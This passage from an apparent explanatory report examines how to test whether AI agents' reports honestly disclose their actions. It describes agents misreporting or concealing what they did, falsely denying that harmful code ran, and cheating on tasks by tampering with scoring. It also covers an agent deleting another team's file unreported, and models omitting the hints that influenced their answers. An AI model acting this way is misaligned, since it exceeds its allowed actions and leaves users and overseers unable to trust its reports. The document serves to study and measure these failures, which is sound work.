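Both studies used sessions from the same public collection, so they are not fully independent. They also cover ordinary work, most of it presumably harmless, and reports may be less complete when something has gone wrong. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran planted harmful code in 62 trials, and only 13 of the final reports mentioned a security problem. Some of those 13 falsely denied that the code had run. A tester who only checked whether a report mentioned a security problem would have counted those denials as disclosures.

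*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. When told to keep going until the work was done, the models broke rules written in internal documents in 43.6 per cent of runs, and their final reports often didn't disclose it. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the model had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it, so the models can't usually have missed the rule.

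All these comparisons measure only the first of the four things, whether the account matches what the agent did.

### Testing the reasons

Researchers usually test reasons by planting one. The experiment goes like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, assume that the hint caused the change.
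4. Check whether the model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is the usual baseline. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed their answers 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Models acknowledged a hint least often when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before (35.5 per cent) and most often when it came from a stolen answer key (79.4 per cent).

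These higher figures don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young thinks the difference is probably because the new hints were more obvious and the judge counted more things as an acknowledgement, and that the model itself may also have changed.

Another of Young's results matters more to someone who reads only the final answer. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers. However, the models only had to pick an answer, not list what had influenced them. The shop owner didn't ask for a list of influences either, and she reads the report without the reasoning.

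A high score in a hint experiment is also weaker evidence than a low one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model that admits to using the planted hint may still leave out other things that affected its answer. The tester knows about the hint only because they planted it, and doesn't know what else influenced the model.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its explanation implies. The test doesn't need a planted reason. If the shop owner's assistant said it had picked a carrier because it delivered on Saturdays, a tester could rerun the task in a simulation where that carrier doesn't. If the assistant picked the same carrier again, it probably hadn't given its real reason, although it might have had a second reason that was enough by itself. This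 test suits an assistant better than multiple-choice questions do, but somebody has to build the simulation.

### Legible to whom?

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score a model's reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether it contains every step that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer.

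In one of their examples, a user asks for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. Reasoning that consists only of "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips most of the derivation. A complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the user asked in English.

Emmons and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the legibility and coverage of five models' reasoning on hard problems in science, mathematics and logic. Average legibility ranged from 97 to 99.9 per cent of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95 to 99.4 per cent.

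Legibility corresponds to the third measure, whether the user understands. Coverage is closer to the first, but it concerns reasoning steps, not actions such as sending an email. Emmons and colleagues say that neither score shows whether the written reasoning is the model's real reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues offer the scores as a warning system, and they are useful for that. If a new training method turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, the legibility score would drop. But scores near 100 per cent don't mean that users can follow their assistants. No users took part, and the models were solving exam-style problems, not doing a night's work. They got credit only for problems they had solved correctly. The scoring rules also don't penalise length, so a clear English account of all 2,000 of the assistant's steps could get full marks on both scales and still be useless to someone who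 has to open a shop in ten minutes.

### How often there is something to object to

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

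| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, somebody asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

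The cheating rate is relevant to the fourth measure, because people would object to most of these actions, but it doesn't measure whether an agent admits to them. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs and never admits it would still top the table, ahead of one that cheats in 4 per cent and always admits it. A buyer who cares about honest reports would need to know both how often a model cheats and how often it admits cheating.

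Gray Swan also decides what counts as cheating, and users may care more about other things. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI model sorted them. It put 43 per cent under "overeagerness", 17 per cent under destructive actions and only 6 per cent under reward hacking, the kind of cheating Gray Swan tests. The last figure may be low partly because people can't complain about cheating they never discovered. Even so, the shop owner's complaint about her spreadsheet would fit best under overeagerness, and an assistant with a very low cheating rate could still replace her spreadsheet.

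A model's own view of what is objectionable isn't a safe guide either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which every model sometimes broke the rules or went beyond the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, cheating rates over 475 runs included 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but described it as allowed, which is also a problem for confession training. AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

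### A worked test

A test of disclosure should therefore start with the actions users object to, then check whether the report includes each one and whether the reader understands it. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a company has its assistant carry out 200 simulated tasks for small shops, while separate software keeps the log. The company then takes these steps:

1. It shows a group of shop owners a plain description of everything significant the assistant did, with as much time as they want, and asks what they would have objected to. They find an objectionable action in 40 of the runs.
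2. It checks the assistant's reports for those 40 actions. The reports mention 30.
3. It gives the reports to other shop owners, who have two minutes for each and must say what, if anything, they object to. They pick out 18 of the 30.

The disclosure rate is 30/40, or 75 per cent. The noticing rate is 18/30, or 60 per cent. The combined rate is

0.75 × 0.60 = 18/40 = 45 per cent

A company could truthfully advertise that its assistant discloses three quarters of the things users object to, even though users find out about fewer than half of them.

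The company might try to improve the disclosure rate by asking for longer reports, or for shorter ones that put possible objections first.

| Report | Mentioned, of 40 | Noticed | Disclosure | Noticing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one page | 30 | 18 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Longer, five pages | 36 | 12 | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| Shorter, likely objections first | 28 | 21 | 70% | 75% | 52.5% |

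The longer report could list six more of the actions, but readers with two minutes don't reach the fourth page. It would do better than the original only if its noticing rate stayed above 50 per cent. The combined rate is a better measure than disclosure alone, which would favour the longest report, or noticing alone, which might favour a report that mentioned very little.

With only 40 objectionable actions, a combined rate of 45 per cent could be off by about 15 points in either direction by chance. The company would need several hundred such actions to be confident that the shorter report was better than the original.

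### Counting false alarms

The combined rate can still mislead, because it ignores the other 160 runs. An assistant could begin every report with a list of everything it had done, under the heading "You may object to the following". The list would include all 40 actions, and a nervous reader who objected to everything would notice them all. She would learn nothing from the resulting combined rate of 100 per cent.

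Suppose readers of the original report object to something in 16 of the 160 harmless runs, a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. Then 18 of their 34 alarms, or 53 per cent, are correct. That might be tolerable, but a test with so many bad runs makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be with a better assistant. If an assistant did something objectionable in only 1 per cent of runs, 10,000 runs would contain 100 bad ones. At the same rates, readers would raise 45 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct. A shop owner who kept querying harmless work would soon stop reading the reports. Avoiding needless worry in reports therefore becomes more important as assistants misbehave less often.

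*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recreates reported accidents with AI agents and pairs each with a matching version without the hazard. In one pair, an agent fixes the same bug in both versions, but the program's tests erase a company's live database in the first and only a temporary one in the second. A good report should alarm the reader in the first version and reassure her in the second, so such pairs would help to count false alarms. Code checks afterwards whether the data survived, because agents misreport what they did.

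### Stand-ins for users and for real work

Companies would like an AI model to do all this judging, because people are slow and expensive. This can work reasonably well for checking a report against a log. Yang and colleagues built an AI detector that found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims in real reports, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60 per cent when they simply asked it to look for such claims. The detector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, though installations of that kind normally create one.

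Other AI judges have done much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether logs supported 99 claims. It accepted 67 per cent of them, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36 per cent, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. In Young's study, models acknowledged the professor's hint 54 per cent of the time by one judging method and 97 per cent by another, though both methods were applied to the same answers. Any single figure for honesty depends a good deal on who or what is judging.

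Testers can sometimes check an assistant's actions without a judge. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and plants opportunities to cheat that software can detect automatically. But software can't detect whether a shop owner has understood a paragraph. An AI judge can predict her answer, much as the marking model in HumanAgencyBench came close to people's average opinion. But it reads five pages as easily as one, so it is least like her in how easily it can follow an account, which is what the test is supposed to measure. A company could use an AI judge to screen hundreds of draft reports, then try the best few on people.

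Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for a model that acts strategically. The studies of real coding sessions avoid this problem because the agents were doing real work for developers. But testers can't plant harmful actions in a customer's business, so they don't know how many there were to find. The two kinds of evidence are best used together. If an assistant's reports contain false claims in 5 per cent of tests and 37 per cent of real jobs, the company shouldn't rely on the tests.

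The readers in a test can be unrealistic too. People who know that they are looking for problems, and that a fifth of the reports contain one, will read more carefully than someone with customers waiting. The 60 per cent noticing rate would probably be lower in a shop.

Testing accounts on the wrong people would be worse still. Nearly all the research comparing reports with logs concerns programmers, and experts did the checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for records of other kinds of work, but one of the two collections they considered had no written account from the agent to compare, and they didn't get to processing the other. An engineer would understand "Moved the surcharge table into a config module" at once, but might pass over a carrier's name that the shop owner would recognise as her cousin's firm. Experts can therefore overestimate what users understand and miss things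 that users would object to.
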